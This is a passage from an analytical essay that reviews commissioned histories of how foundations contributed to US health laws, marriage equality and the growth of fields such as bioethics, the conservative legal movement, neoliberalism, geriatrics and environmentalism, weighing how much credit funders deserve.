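GiveWell checked the study before relying on it. In the review, which Open Philanthropy published, the analyst Ben Rachbach separated the claim that the law passed mainly because of the activists and the political climate from the claim that it covered health care mainly because of the foundations. He found both fairly convincing but had more doubts about the second. He tracked down the sources for eight of the ten statements he thought mattered most. All eight sources matched their footnotes, but two of the statements gave the foundations definite credit with Wright as the only source, and Robert Wood Johnson had paid for Wright's research.

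Rachbach also wondered whether Congress might have found another model. Soskis answered that none of his sources had mentioned one and that earlier schemes were small and local. So the foundations probably deserve most of the credit for the health section, which is a real achievement but a much smaller one than the law as a whole.

The foundations' researchers never studied whether the programme made homeless people healthier, because they thought it would not be worthwhile to study patients who were so hard to follow. Published counts of the people treated range from 85,000 to more than 200,000. The federal version has lasted, with 208 projects by 2009, but the head of the Boston project told Soskis that it paid only for treatment in shelters and on the streets, and not for the project's doctors to work in hospitals. This change weakened a link the foundations had wanted to build. Foscarinis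 later worried that by asking only for emergency help, the activists had missed a chance to win more housing.

### The Affordable Care Act

The Affordable Care Act of 2010 extended health insurance to millions of Americans through subsidies, regulated insurance markets and an expanded Medicaid program. Soskis set out to study only how Atlantic Philanthropies contributed to the law by supporting Health Care for America Now, a coalition of unions and campaign groups. He soon found that other funders had been at work for decades, so he widened the study to include them.

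The coalition raised just over $47 million. Atlantic gave $26.5 million, George Soros $5 million and the California Endowment $4 million, and the coalition's own members contributed about $9 million. Atlantic paid up front, without waiting for evidence of results, so the coalition could plan a long campaign. Few American foundations could have copied this, because US law limits their funding of lobbying. Atlantic was headquartered in Bermuda, so the limits did not apply to it.

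A little under $20 million went on advertising, which an evaluation commissioned by Atlantic judged to have had limited effect. More than $17 million went on fieldwork, nearly all of it through state groups that already knew their local politicians. The coalition counted 873,000 calls to Congress, but the Obama campaign's organisation counted 1.5 million, and AARP, the lobby for older Americans, reported nearly 1.3 million emails and faxes.

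Soskis tried to find out whether the coalition's campaign changed votes. Marc Stier, who ran the Pennsylvania campaign, said that two wavering House Democrats had let him know that his group made the difference. The coalition's director also claimed to have helped persuade a Colorado congresswoman, but her former press officer said that the coalition had very little role. Such statements are weak evidence, since politicians like to flatter their allies and also like to look independent. Soskis gave more weight to what their offices had done at the time. Some offices called the coalition for help when opponents' calls began to outnumber supporters'. In August 2009, conservative Tea Party protesters disrupted lawmakers' public meetings across the country. By Stier's count, supporters of reform outnumbered them at about 40 of 44 events in Pennsylvania.

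Part of the campaign may have been counterproductive. The coalition rallied the left around a "public option", a government insurance plan that would compete with private ones. The final law left it out. Several people told Soskis that the public option held progressives together and gave moderate Democrats something to remove from the bill. But Speaker Nancy Pelosi's health adviser thought it distracted from more useful things, such as the size of the subsidies.

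### The funders who came earlier

By the time Atlantic arrived, other foundations had already paid for much of what the campaign used:

- The Robert Wood Johnson Foundation had spent hundreds of millions of dollars on health coverage, quality and cost since 1972. In the early 2000s it paid for research on the harm of having no insurance, and brought old enemies such as the US Chamber of Commerce and a large service workers' union into the same talks.
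- The Public Welfare Foundation supported state health campaigns for years, often with no conditions attached. One of its grants paid the salary of Richard Kirsch, who later became director of Health Care for America Now.
- The Nathan Cummings Foundation paid Kirsch while he was organising the new coalition. It also helped to pay for polling on how to win over voters who already had insurance.
- The Blue Cross Blue Shield of Massachusetts Foundation paid for studies of how that state could cover everyone.

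The Massachusetts studies may have mattered most. They showed that residents were already paying $1.1 billion a year for the care of uninsured people, and that covering everyone would cost another $700 million to $900 million. Massachusetts passed its reform in 2006, the leading Democratic presidential candidates proposed similar plans in the next election, and a Senate committee borrowed wording from the state law for its first draft of the national law. Soskis thought there was good support for the claim that the Massachusetts reform influenced the national law. He was less sure that the foundations had influenced Massachusetts, since the state stood to lose hundreds of millions of dollars in federal money if it did not expand coverage.

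Officials at other foundations resented the attention that Atlantic received. Soskis wrote on HistPhil that the literature is generally biased towards groups that make the final push, because their work happens close to the vote and is easier to document. Atlantic's head of advocacy acknowledged in 2010 that its grants had built on long-term investments by others.

### The paradox of attribution

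Almost everyone Soskis interviewed was confident that philanthropy had helped pass the law, but almost none of them could say which grant had done so. Doneg McDonough, the coalition's legislative director, was certain the law would have failed without foundation-funded work, but added, "Beyond that, it gets a little fuzzy."

Soskis described a paradox in which the more important a law is, the harder it is to credit any one funder with it. A big law attracts many funders, lobbies and politicians who work on the same legislators at the same time, often in coordination, so nobody can see how the bill would have fared without one of them. Many people thought the breadth of the effort was essential to the result, but it also obscures each participant's contribution. All of them also have a reason to claim credit for a big law.

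The paradox limits what historians can know, but it doesn't mean that each funder's effect was small. Suppose ten groups work for a law. If the law needed all ten, each group can truthfully say that it would have failed without them. If any nine would have been enough, no single group changed the outcome, even though the law would have failed if all ten had stayed out. Historians who interviewed the groups would hear much the same thing in both cases.

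Philanthropy Roundtable made the bolder claim that the law was unlikely to have taken effect without Atlantic's money, and pointed out that it passed the Senate without a vote to spare. But a narrow margin supports every contributor's claim equally well. Stier made the same point to explain why he couldn't tell whether one of his own group's marches had mattered. In July 2010, Atlantic's founder, Chuck Feeney, also questioned whether anyone could determine that the money had made a difference.

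Jonathan Oberlander, a health policy scholar whom Soskis interviewed, thought Democrats would have pursued health reform in 2009 with or without the foundations' reports, because they usually try when they hold the presidency. He pointed out that the research had not won a single Republican vote. Open Philanthropy still summarised the study as showing that philanthropy's role was "critical, though not necessarily easily quantifiable". This is a firmer conclusion than the evidence supports, since the evidence consists largely of the opinions of people who worked for reform.

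Foundations' influence on details of the law was easier to trace. The Center on Budget and Policy Priorities, which several foundations supported, had developed a way to check Medicaid applicants' citizenship electronically after finding that paper checks were pushing eligible people out of the scheme. When early Senate bills required paper documents, it persuaded legislators to use its method instead. It also identified a clause that would have given employers a reason not to hire poorer applicants, and agreed a replacement with the White House and the main lobby for big business. Soskis considered the centre's claims among the most precise he had seen, because few others were working on such details. However, he had not verified them independently, and they came mostly from the centre's president.

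A funder who accepts hits-based giving can tolerate some of this uncertainty. If Atlantic's $26.5 million raised the law's chance of passing by one percentage point, that is equivalent to paying $2.65 billion to guarantee its passage, which is small compared with the public spending the law directs. But the one-point figure is a guess, and 36 interviews did not produce an estimate of the actual effect.

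### Marriage equality

On 26 June 2015 the US Supreme Court ruled that same-sex couples have a constitutional right to marry. Soskis (2018), in *Philanthropy's Role in The Fight for Marriage Equality*, treats the ruling as the end of a decades-long movement. He names the Gill Foundation and the Evelyn and Walter Haas, Jr. Fund as especially generous, along with a few rich individuals, including Tim Gill, Jonathan Stryker and Paul Singer.

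The funders paid for court cases as well as persuasion. In 2004, according to Stanford Social Innovation Review, Massachusetts became the first state to let same-sex couples marry, after a lawsuit by a legal group that the Haas fund supported. That year several foundations set up the Civil Marriage Collaborative to coordinate their grants. Bridgespan, a consultancy for non-profits, reports that in early 2005 the Gill and Haas funders called together 26 of the movement's leaders to agree on one strategy.

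The usual figure for the cost, $153 million over 11 years, comes from the funders' own account, Proteus Fund's *Hearts and Minds*, and covers what the collaborative and its partners invested. Candid's *Funding the Marriage Equality Movement* puts the collaborative's grants at roughly $2 million a year. That makes about $22 million over the same period, so the partners must have given most of the $153 million in other ways. The total therefore depends on which partners and grants the funders chose to count.

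Much of the money went towards changing public opinion. Rockefeller Philanthropy Advisors, which advises donors, says the collaborative first presented marriage as a basic civil right. It later argued more simply that letting people marry out of love was fair and harmed nobody. Towards the end, it also paid for litigation. Most Americans opposed same-sex marriage in 2001, but by 2015, according to Candid, 57% supported it.

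Accounts differ on how much of this change the funders caused. Rockefeller Philanthropy Advisors called the collaborative's support essential to winning. Karnofsky was more cautious, writing in his Open Philanthropy post on the study that philanthropy "likely played a role" but that there had also been broad cultural trends, with more gay people living openly and more Americans knowing someone openly gay. Coefficient Giving now says Soskis found that the funders' support was significant, but that cultural and political shifts had made the change possible.

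The cultural explanation is strong. As more people came out, their relatives and colleagues had a reason to change their minds that didn't depend on foundation money. People coming out also made the campaigns possible, because campaigns about loving couples needed couples willing to appear in public. A historian therefore can't easily separate the effect of the campaigns from the effect of people coming out. Comparing states where the funders campaigned with states where they did not would help only a little, since a sensible funder would choose states where it expected to win.

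The lawsuits are easier to follow. In Massachusetts, a grantee brought the case and a court decided it, so the sequence is clear, though other lawyers might have brought a similar case a few years later.

### The smaller cases

Five more of the commissioned studies cover narrower changes or the founding of organisations, and credit is much harder to assign in some than in others.

| Study | What happened | How easy it is to assign credit |
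|---|---|---|
| Pew and drug safety (Tweel) | Pew put the safety of the drug supply chain on Congress's agenda in 2011 and built the coalition behind the 2012 law | Fairly easy, though regulators, drug companies and politicians helped |
| Founding of the Center on Budget and Policy Priorities (Kahn) | A foundation director, Dick Boone, had the idea for the centre | Easy for the founding, harder for what the centre later achieved |
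| The centre and state tax credits (Kahn) | The centre worked for state tax credits for low earners | Easier than for a national law, because states can be compared |
| Founding of the Center for Global Development (Soskis) | Donors backed a new think tank on aid and poverty | Easy for the founding, hard for its effect on governments |
| Clinton Health Access Initiative (Tweel) | The initiative worked to bring down the price of HIV drugs in poor countries | Mixed: prices are on record, but manufacturers and other buyers also affected them |

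Of the case studies, Pew's campaign comes closest to a clear win for one funder. Open Philanthropy quoted Tweel's conclusion that Pew had also helped word the bill and had kept weak proposals from replacing strong ones. This fits Soskis's paradox, since drug ingredient safety drew far fewer participants than health insurance did.

Pew's later policy work may also owe something to the homelessness programme. Pew had little experience of policy work in 1983, and Rebecca Rimel, who ran the programme there and later became Pew's president, told Soskis that she had wanted to show the board what such work could do. If she succeeded, the $25 million programme also changed how Pew itself gave money.

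### Patience and timing

Coefficient Giving says its historical research shows the need for patience, because progress rarely happens quickly. *The Track Record of Policy-Oriented Philanthropy*, also from Coefficient Giving, adds that many claimed successes took a long time, sometimes more than ten years, and had diffuse effects. The commissioned studies mostly agree, but the timescales differ. Marriage equality took the collaborative 11 years, while Pew needed about one year to get from the agenda to a law. Health Care for the Homeless went from an announcement to a federal programme in under four years, but only because activists had started in 1978 and someone else had funded the slower early work.

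Timing mattered at least as much. A Senate aide told Soskis that the period when Congress is looking for ideas can be quite short, and that researchers have difficulty introducing new ones once negotiations start. After President Clinton's health plan failed in 1994, many health researchers felt they had not been ready, and foundations spent the following years making sure they would be next time. In both health cases, patience was useful when it meant preparing data, a tested model and a group of people who already knew each other.

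This is a problem for funders who want proof of results, because credit is hardest to assign for the preparation and easiest for the final push. A foundation that renewed only grants with traceable effects would have backed Atlantic's campaign but might well have dropped the Public Welfare Foundation's support for state groups, which gave that campaign much of its field structure.

It is also easier to praise a foundation's patience after its cause has succeeded. According to one account of the Robert Wood Johnson Foundation's work, the foundation's reports on the uninsured in the 1980s and 1990s "landed with a muffled thud" because the public was not paying attention. The reports now look like groundwork, but in 2000 they would have looked much like spending on a failing cause. The commissioned studies include few failed causes for comparison, since Open Philanthropy mostly chose cases that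 had succeeded.

The Affordable Care Act study includes one useful comparison, from the political scientist Theda Skocpol. A bill to cap carbon emissions failed in the same Congress that passed health reform. Skocpol argued that health reformers had invested in a national network that could press legislators in their home districts, and that climate campaigners had not. She may be right, but the bills differed in many other ways, including how long Democrats had been promising them.

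## How did philanthropy help new fields of research and advocacy to grow?

Most of the commissioned historians began their accounts when networks like the health reformers' already existed. *Some Case Studies in Early Field Growth* (Muehlhauser 2017) covers an earlier stage, when a field is a few people with an idea and perhaps one interested donor.

Muehlhauser, who had no training as a historian, picked eight fields and read or skimmed more than 50 book-length histories. Six grew: bioethics, the conservative legal movement, neoliberalism, American geriatrics, American environmentalism and animal advocacy. The other two, cryonics and molecular nanotechnology, stayed small. He announced the findings in *New Report on Early Field Growth* on 26 April 2017.

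### The two conclusions

Muehlhauser mainly concluded that funders have already tried most of the obvious ways to build a young field, and that these "often work". For a field of research, they include workshops, conferences, fellowships, courses, professorships, research centres and requests for proposals. For an advocacy movement, they include student clubs, local gatherings and popular media.

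He also concluded that fields grow in very different ways. Some grew with money from a few large foundations, and others with small gifts, government grants or company money. Some funders were active and others passive. In some fields, growth came mostly from deliberate work by members and funders, and in others from outside events such as a war or a recession.

"Often" is imprecise, and Muehlhauser did not count the fields that used these methods and failed to grow. He also drew on cases he studied but did not write up, so readers can't check all of his evidence. He used "work" to mean that the field grew. He took no position on whether neoliberalism had been good for the world, and noted that people still argue about bioethics.

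The second conclusion also weakens the first. If a scandal makes the public want a new kind of expert, any workshops running at the time will look successful. The cases therefore need to be checked for other events that could explain a field's growth.

| Field | Who mainly paid | Outside events that helped | How closely Muehlhauser looked |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bioethics | Foundations and federal agencies | New medical machines, research scandals, court cases | Fairly thoroughly, with ten annotated sources |
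| Conservative legal movement | Foundations and companies | A national turn to the right | Under ten hours, mostly on one book |
| Neoliberalism | Big business and rich individuals | The economic crises of the 1970s | Skimmed several histories |
| Geriatrics | The John A. Hartford Foundation | An ageing population | A few sources, chiefly one conversation |
| Environmentalism | Members and small donors | A sudden rise in public concern | Several histories, more quickly |
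| Animal advocacy | Members and small donors | Exposés of factory farming | Briefly, with one conversation as a main source |

Muehlhauser warned that his impressions of every field except bioethics were "even more likely to be mistaken", and he mostly did not cite sources for them.

### Bioethics

Bioethics is the study of moral questions in medicine and biology, such as whether a doctor may experiment on a patient without consent. According to Muehlhauser, outsiders took over the subject because the medical profession had neglected it.

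Until the 1960s, American doctors treated medical ethics as their own affair, and for most of them it meant doing competently what was best for the patient. The American Medical Association had a written code, but from 1903 it left each doctor to decide what the code required. New machines then left doctors with choices that the code didn't cover. Hospitals had too few dialysis machines for everyone with kidney failure, and ventilators could keep a body going after the brain had stopped working. The public also learned of abuses in research. In the Tuskegee study, the US Public Health Service left about 400 poor black men with syphilis untreated, without telling them, to watch the disease develop.

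In 1968 Senator Walter Mondale held hearings on a proposed national commission to study such questions. Christiaan Barnard, the South African surgeon who had just performed the first human heart transplant, told him that a commission would insult American doctors. Barnard's teacher, Owen Wangensteen, said that "the fellow who holds the apple can peel it best" and that he could not see how theologians, lawyers or philosophers would help.

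Theologians and philosophers took up bioethics, at first at conferences and then as a full-time job. When courts and government commissions wanted advice in the 1970s and 1980s, these people had already thought through the issues, and they had a lasting influence on early laws and rulings. They also wrote the textbooks. There had been no market for a book on bioethics because medical schools had not taught it. Once the schools began to, they used *Principles of Biomedical Ethics*, by Tom Beauchamp and James Childress, and students learned to discuss the subject in terms of autonomy, justice, doing good and avoiding harm.

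### What the foundations paid for

Two institutes gave the new bioethicists a place to work. One was the Hastings Center, which Daniel Callahan and Willard Gaylin founded in 1969 with money from the Rockefeller Foundation, the federal National Endowment for the Humanities, John D. Rockefeller III and Elizabeth Dollard. Callahan had expected a staff of four or five and a budget under $500,000 a year. By the end of the 1970s the centre had 15 staff and an annual budget of almost $1 million. It ran summer workshops, hosted visiting scholars and published the field's leading journal.

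The Kennedy Institute of Ethics opened at Georgetown University in July 1971, with $1.35 million from the Kennedy Foundation. Within three years it had 20 full-time scholars and 55 graduate students. It also built a research library, edited an encyclopedia and made television programmes. The foundation also paid for ethics programmes at Harvard's School of Public Health and the University of Wisconsin's medical school.

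The Hastings Center stayed outside universities, unlike the Kennedy Institute. John D. Rockefeller III had advised Callahan and Gaylin that joining one would be foolish, and according to the encyclopedia article *Bioethics Centers*, the center feared losing its mix of disciplines. Dozens of centres opened over the next 30 years, almost all inside universities, probably because a university can keep paying salaries after a foundation's funding ends.

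Beauchamp's work shows the clearest link between a grant and a result. Around 1973 the Kennedy Institute gave him an office, a secretary and research assistants. In late 1976 he joined the staff of a national commission on research with human subjects, which Congress had created, and became the main author of its Belmont Report on the ethics of such research. At the same time he was writing *Principles of Biomedical Ethics* with Childress, also of the Kennedy Institute. So one foundation was supporting the people who wrote two of the field's most influential documents. Without Beauchamp, the commission would have found another author, but the principles might have been different.

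Muehlhauser concluded that philanthropists and other early funders "likely played a major role" in revolutionising medical ethics, spending $10 million to $20 million from the late 1960s through the 1970s. He did not show how he reached that total. In footnotes to the study, he quotes Renée Fox and Judith Swazey, who wrote a history of the field and knew of no research that would allow a comparison of its funding sources over time. The figure is best read as a guess at the order of magnitude.

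### How many medical schools required ethics?

The most striking evidence of the field's success is a pair of figures that Muehlhauser took from the historian and philosopher Robert Baker, but the second appears to be a mistake. In 1972 no American medical school required a course in medical ethics, and in 1984, according to Baker, 84% did. The 1972 figure comes from a survey that 94 schools answered.

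The encyclopedia article *Bioethics Education* reports that a 1985 study found 84% of schools taught "human values" in some form in the first two years. *Time for a unified approach to medical ethics* (Lakhan, Hamlat and colleagues, 2009) gives the same percentage for the same year, also for "human values". That category is broader than ethics, and a school can teach a subject without requiring a course in it. *Teaching Ethics in the Health Care Setting Part I* (Coutts, 1991), which reviews the surveys of the period, gives a much lower figure for required courses.

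| Year | Schools | What the schools reported |
|---|---|---|
| 1972 | 94 | None required a course in medical ethics |
| 1974 | 107 | 97 taught some medical ethics and 6 required it |
| 1982 | 127 | All but one taught some medical ethics and 38 required a course |
| 1985 | Not stated | 84% taught "human values" in the first two years |
| 1989 | 127 | 43 had a separate required course and 100 covered ethics inside other required courses |
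| 2000 | 125 | 46 had a separate required course and 104 taught ethics as part of a required course |

By these counts, the share of schools with a required ethics course rose from none to 30% in ten years, but reached only 37% by 2000. By 1989, though, about four in five schools covered ethics somewhere in their required courses, so most new doctors got some compulsory teaching in it. Muehlhauser was right that the subject spread quickly, but the change by 1984 was much smaller than the two numbers suggest.

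The surveys also help explain what caused the growth. According to Coutts, medical schools at Pennsylvania State University, the University of Florida and Stony Brook set up humanities programmes in the late 1960s, when the Hastings Center was new or did not yet exist. By 1974, three years after the Kennedy Institute opened, nine in ten of the schools that answered the survey already taught some ethics. The institutes supplied books and trained teachers, but medical schools had begun to want them independently. Lakhan and colleagues credit later growth partly to a 1985 accreditation standard that required schools to teach ethical subjects to stay accredited.

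Government had a similar effect on hospitals. In a survey reported in 1983, only 4.3% of larger hospitals had an ethics committee. A presidential commission then encouraged hospitals to set them up and published a model law for doing so. Baker writes that 60% of hospitals had one by 1985.

### Would bioethics have grown without the foundations?

Fox and Swazey thought it highly likely that bioethics would have been "stillborn" without money from private foundations and federal agencies. Their claim covers both kinds of funder together, and the federal share was large. The National Endowment for the Humanities supported the Hastings Center, a fellowship programme and a project on moral problems in medicine. The National Institutes of Health paid for early studies of human experimentation. Muehlhauser thought the field would have grown much more slowly without its early philanthropic funders,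 though he said it was hard to be sure.

He relied heavily on Baker for the idea that bioethicists filled a vacuum. Baker's best evidence was a comparison with Europe, where doctors had the same machines and dilemmas but medical societies never gave up authority over ethics. The Royal Dutch Medical Association negotiated the rules on euthanasia directly with the legal authorities, and bioethicists had little say. If Baker is right, American bioethics owed much of its influence to a decision doctors made in 1903, and the same grants would have achieved less in the Netherlands.

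The historian James Mohr, in *Robert Baker, Before Bioethics*, found the argument largely persuasive but saw two serious problems. Baker never made clear whom he counted as the medical profession, so readers can't tell exactly who had failed. He also wrote about formal codes but said almost nothing about whether they had changed what ordinary doctors did. If most doctors had always ignored the codes, the vacuum was mainly one of public authority, though that was still the kind that mattered to courts and legislators.

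Baker has since shifted his emphasis, and *Making Modern Medical Ethics* (Baker 2024) credits civil rights leaders, feminists and medical whistleblowers such as Peter Buxtun, who helped to uncover the Tuskegee study. Maehle (2025), in *Robert Baker, Making Modern Medical Ethics*, calls this account a complement to the older histories and suggests that some readers will still prefer to credit changes in American health care and institutions such as the Hastings Center and the Kennedy Institute. Baker's newer account makes the foundations' counterfactual impact look smaller, since the whistleblowers would have created demand for new rules even if no one had endowed an institute.

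One clear success for the foundations was that bioethics carried on without their regular support, because universities and hospitals had made it part of their ordinary work. Callahan recalled that after the 1980s none of the big national foundations that had supported the Hastings Center regularly made grants for bioethics. Between 1995 and 1998, only about 5% of the 1,000 leading American foundations made any grant in the area.

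Muehlhauser thought the early funders had done most of the obvious things and "got lucky" in how much came of it. He could not find out whether they had been active or passive. He pointed out that many of them were still alive and could be asked, but Open Philanthropy does not seem to have commissioned anyone to ask them.

### The conservative legal movement

The conservative legal movement is the network of scholars, students, judges and law firms that has moved American law to the right since the 1970s. Muehlhauser's account follows Teles's *The Rise of the Conservative Legal Movement* (2008). Muehlhauser thought the book might be the most impressive history he had read for the project, and checked it only briefly against others. Somin (2009), in *Lessons from the Rise of Legal Conservatism*, called it the best and most thorough account. But a reviewer at The Volokh Conspiracy, a law blog,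 described it as mostly a study of libertarian organisations and academic movements, rather than of the legal right as a whole.

The conservatives were reacting to a network on the left that philanthropy had helped to build. From the 1950s, the Ford Foundation spent heavily on legal aid, law school fellowships and public interest law firms, which bring cases for a cause rather than for a paying client. By the 1960s, as Teles tells it, liberals had a near-monopoly on moral authority in the profession, and idealistic young lawyers were almost by definition liberal.

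The first conservative success was law and economics, which studies legal rules by asking how people will respond to them and what the results will cost. It began at the University of Chicago in the 1940s and 1950s. The economist Friedrich Hayek arranged for the Volker Fund, a free-market foundation, to pay for Aaron Director, one of the field's founders, to come to Chicago. Early scholars made rapid progress because the ideas were good and nobody had applied them. Douglas Baird, later dean of Chicago's law school, joked that he won tenure by telling bankruptcy lawyers that a dollar today is worth more than a dollar tomorrow.

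Henry Manne turned law and economics into a field. He raised money for economics seminars for law professors, the first law school centre in the subject, and fellowships that put economists through law school. He later ran George Mason University's law school, which built its curriculum around economics. Of his 33 fellows, 16 found academic jobs. That is a good record, but people who win fellowships would often have done well anyway.

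The John M. Olin Foundation learned about law and economics from Manne, did some reading, and became the field's largest funder for decades. It began by funding centres and programmes at a few elite schools. Once Chicago, Yale and Harvard had theirs, other schools wanted one too, and between 1986 and 1989 Olin-funded programmes opened at eight more, including Stanford and Columbia. From 1985 to 1989 Olin and other conservative foundations gave the field at least $4.45 million, or over $9 million in 2017 dollars. Muehlhauser noted that Olin's early grants were passive and its later ones active. A funder that starts this way learns which strategy to pursue from someone else's proposal.

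### The course for judges

Manne also ran an economics course for federal judges, which trained almost half of them between 1976 and 1999. The evidence of its counterfactual impact is better than for anything else in Muehlhauser's cases, and was published after he wrote them. *Ideas Have Consequences* (Ash, Chen and Naidu, 2026) studied the course using all published opinions of the federal appeals courts and a million criminal sentences from the trial courts.

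Ash and colleagues measured how each judge's decisions changed after attending the course. Simply comparing judges who attended with judges who didn't would be misleading, because conservative judges might have been keener to go. The year a judge attended was partly a matter of chance, because the course was popular with judges of all backgrounds and often oversubscribed, and Manne's organisation gave out places in order of application.

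In an earlier working paper, Ash and colleagues reported that the course led judges to use more economic language and give more conservative rulings in economic cases. After the course, judges also ruled against regulators more often, favoured laxer enforcement of competition law, and gave more and longer prison sentences.

The study shows that the course changed rulings, but not whether someone else would have taught judges economics if Manne had not. He seems to have had few rivals. The study also leaves open whether the course was education or lobbying. The Intercept (2018) reported that companies had sponsored the seminars and that critics called them propaganda. Manne answered that they were nonpartisan and that the lecturers had included the left-leaning economist Paul Samuelson as well as Milton Friedman. Naidu and his co-authors, citing training materials and internal documents, thought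 this balance had hidden a clear agenda.

### The report that changed the funders' minds

Conservative public interest law firms did much worse at first. Early firms, such as the Pacific Legal Foundation, each covered a region and depended on local businessmen, who dropped their free-market principles whenever state intervention suited them. According to a reviewer in the Claremont Review of Books, these firms kept their distance from Washington and mostly wrote briefs in other people's cases, choosing ones that mattered to their business patrons.

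Michael Horowitz, a conservative activist, wrote a report for the Scaife Foundation that circulated widely among conservative donors. Muehlhauser dates it to 1980, but *Unfinished Legal Business*, in City Journal, says Horowitz was circulating it in the late 1970s. He told funders to organise by issue rather than region, move most of the work to Washington, rely less on business, and compete with liberals for the best students. He also told them to stop paying for activities that were easy to count but achieved little.

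Many foundations cut their support for the work he had criticised, and by the 1990s they had moved their money to groups that followed his recommendations. The Center for Individual Rights (1989) and the Institute for Justice (1991) brought important cases to the Supreme Court and won some of them, which none of the older firms had come close to doing.

Foundations also funded the Federalist Society, which conservative law students started in the early 1980s because they felt out of place in liberal law schools. It holds debates and conferences, and runs student and lawyer groups. Teles thought its most important product was the network of people who met through it, because each new project could find lawyers and allies there.

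Muehlhauser wrote that the movement's funders had criticised their own strategy, changed course and succeeded "as a result". This is the only one of his six cases in which the same funders tried two approaches in the same field, so it comes closest to testing whether strategy mattered. But political conditions also changed. *What Consequences Do Ideas Have*, a review of Teles's book, ties the movement's rise to the decay of the New Deal political order and to Ronald Reagan's presidency. By 1991 Republican presidents had been appointing federal judges for a decade, so a conservative law firm of any design would have found the courts friendlier than in 1975.

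The political turn would probably have helped the movement much less without the new firms and the people whose training the foundations had funded. Somin considered Teles's most important finding to be that lasting legal change needs a supply of trained advocates, law firms and judges, as well as voters or interest groups who want it. The funders therefore deserve real credit, though nobody has estimated how much.

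### Teles's lessons, and his warning

Muehlhauser quoted Teles's own conclusions at length. The most serious mistake a would-be imitator could make, Teles wrote, would be to create "carbon copies" of the conservatives' organisations. The Federalist Society worked because it answered a particular weakness, the isolation of conservative students in liberal schools. A movement without that weakness would get little from a copy. Teles thought these lessons would travel better:

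- Be honest about what is failing, as the Horowitz Report was.
- Expect change from new organisations, because old ones adapt late or not at all.
- Spread money over many bets and learn from the results, without relying on a grand plan.
- Accept goals that are hard to measure, and judge the people who run a project from close up.
- Pay for arguments about basic ideas. Conservative lawyers spent decades debating how to read the Constitution, and changed their position more than once.
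- Treat networks as a by-product. Judges and professors went to Manne's seminars because the economics was interesting, and would have been less likely to go to an event designed for making contacts.
- Be ready to wait decades for an effect.

These lessons are in slight tension with Muehlhauser's first conclusion. If the obvious methods often work, a funder can start paying for the usual fellowships and centres, but Teles argued that the value of each depends on what the field lacks at the time. The two views are compatible if funders draw options from the usual list and choose among them using close knowledge of the field.

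Teles's advice to trust people over measurements resembles Karnofsky's 2016 essay, which had already cited the conservative legal movement as a hit. But the movement's funders presumably trusted the first law firms too, and gave them millions of dollars before Horowitz explained why they were failing. The funders needed a critic as well as good people to trust. The Federalist Society and the Olin Foundation later ran a fellowship for aspiring law professors. Teles thought it was too early to tell whether the fellowship had worked, because law schools had meanwhile become more willing to hire conservatives.

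### Neoliberalism

Neoliberalism is the movement that revived free-market economics against central planning and, later, against the post-war welfare state. The usual story begins in 1938, when 26 thinkers met to discuss a book by the journalist Walter Lippmann. Hayek founded the Mont Pèlerin Society in 1947 to keep such people in touch, and persuaded donors to fund scholars, journalists and think tanks rather than short-term politics. When high inflation and unemployment struck together in the 1970s and the post-war currency system collapsed, neoliberals had an alternative ready, and within a few years Margaret Thatcher and Ronald Reagan were in office.

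Muehlhauser knew the story of neoliberalism's rise partly from an article written for the effective altruism community, which presented the movement as a model to learn from. He checked this account against histories by the movement's supporters and critics. He thought it was roughly right but left out much of the role of luck and, above all, of big business. Neoliberal policies mean lower taxes and lighter regulation for companies and their owners, who can afford to promote them and have done so aggressively since the 1970s. He suggested this may be the biggest single reason for the movement's success. If so, a field whose ideas don't bring anyone financial gain could follow the same strategy and achieve much less.

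These are impressions from skimming, and Muehlhauser did not estimate what would have happened without the early donors. The economic crises would still have come, governments would still have looked for new policies, and businesses would still have paid someone to argue their case. The early money may have mattered most for the quality of the ideas that were ready in 1975, an effect that historians find hard to trace.

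The histories of neoliberalism and the conservative legal movement also overlap. Hayek arranged the money that brought Director to Chicago, and some of the same scholars and donors appear in both. They are therefore not fully independent successes for patient investment in ideas.

### Geriatrics

Geriatrics, the medical care of old people, had its own journals and professional societies by the early 1980s, but the United States had few practitioners for the number of people who would soon need them. The John A. Hartford Foundation gave up most of its other work to build the field. It paid for centres, doctoral and postdoctoral researchers, the training of doctors, nurses and social workers, and new curricula. It also worked with grantees to get geriatrics questions into medical licensing exams, to give schools a reason to teach the subject even without a grant.

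By 2012 the Hartford Foundation had made 560 grants in geriatrics, worth $451 million, or about $15 million a year. Before adjusting for inflation, the early funding of bioethics totalled about as much as one year of Hartford's programme. Some of the difference is because geriatrics needed a workforce, while bioethics needed a few hundred scholars whom courts and schools would listen to.

Muehlhauser called Hartford a typical case, in which a foundation funded the obvious things to try, and many worked while others disappointed. He had "little doubt" that the field would have grown much more slowly without it, and described the foundation as perhaps second in importance only to the Veterans Administration, the federal health service for former soldiers. This is plausible, since Hartford funded the subject for 30 years when few others were funding it. But his main source on the funding was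 a conversation with Norman Volk, and another was the foundation's own annual report. He gave no figures for the number of specialists in the country before and after the funding, and he found it hard to judge how efficiently Hartford had spent the money.

### Environmentalism

In 1965, 17% of Americans in a Gallup poll chose air and water pollution as a problem that needed more government attention. By 1970, 53% did. The first Earth Day, in April 1970, reportedly drew 20 million people to some 12,000 local events, although Muehlhauser could not find the origin of the attendance figure. The Sierra Club grew from 16,500 members in 1960 to 246,000 in 1985.

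Large foundations had little to do with most of this. Members and small donors have provided most of the money for the biggest environmental organisations, and Muehlhauser thought big philanthropists had helped with only a negligible share of the Earth Day events. He concluded that the movement's growth had been relatively "organic" and even accidental. The movement also lacked the rich natural backers that neoliberalism had, because the benefits of clean air and wilderness are spread thinly over many people and protecting them often costs companies money.

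His best example of an accident is the National Environmental Policy Act of 1969. Senator Henry Jackson came up with the bill, and the big environmental groups played almost no part in it. Its vague requirement that federal agencies report on the environmental effects of their projects nearly dropped out of the final text. Campaigners later realised that they could sue agencies over missing or inadequate reports, and judges read the requirement broadly. These lawsuits became one of the movement's most important tools.

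Foundations may have mattered more here than Muehlhauser's summary suggests. He cites the political scientist Christopher Bosso, who found that foundations gave critical early money to virtually every environmental organisation created in the 1960s and early 1970s. In a footnote about the liberal legal network, he also quotes Teles's list of groups that began with Ford Foundation money. The list includes the Natural Resources Defense Council, the Environmental Defense Fund and the Sierra Club Legal Defense Fund, which are law groups of the kind that could use the 1969 act. The act wasn't designed to help them, but its lucky clause was much more useful because funders had already paid for lawyers. So foundations probably had little counterfactual impact on public concern for the environment, but rather more on what the movement could do with that concern in court.

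### Animal advocacy

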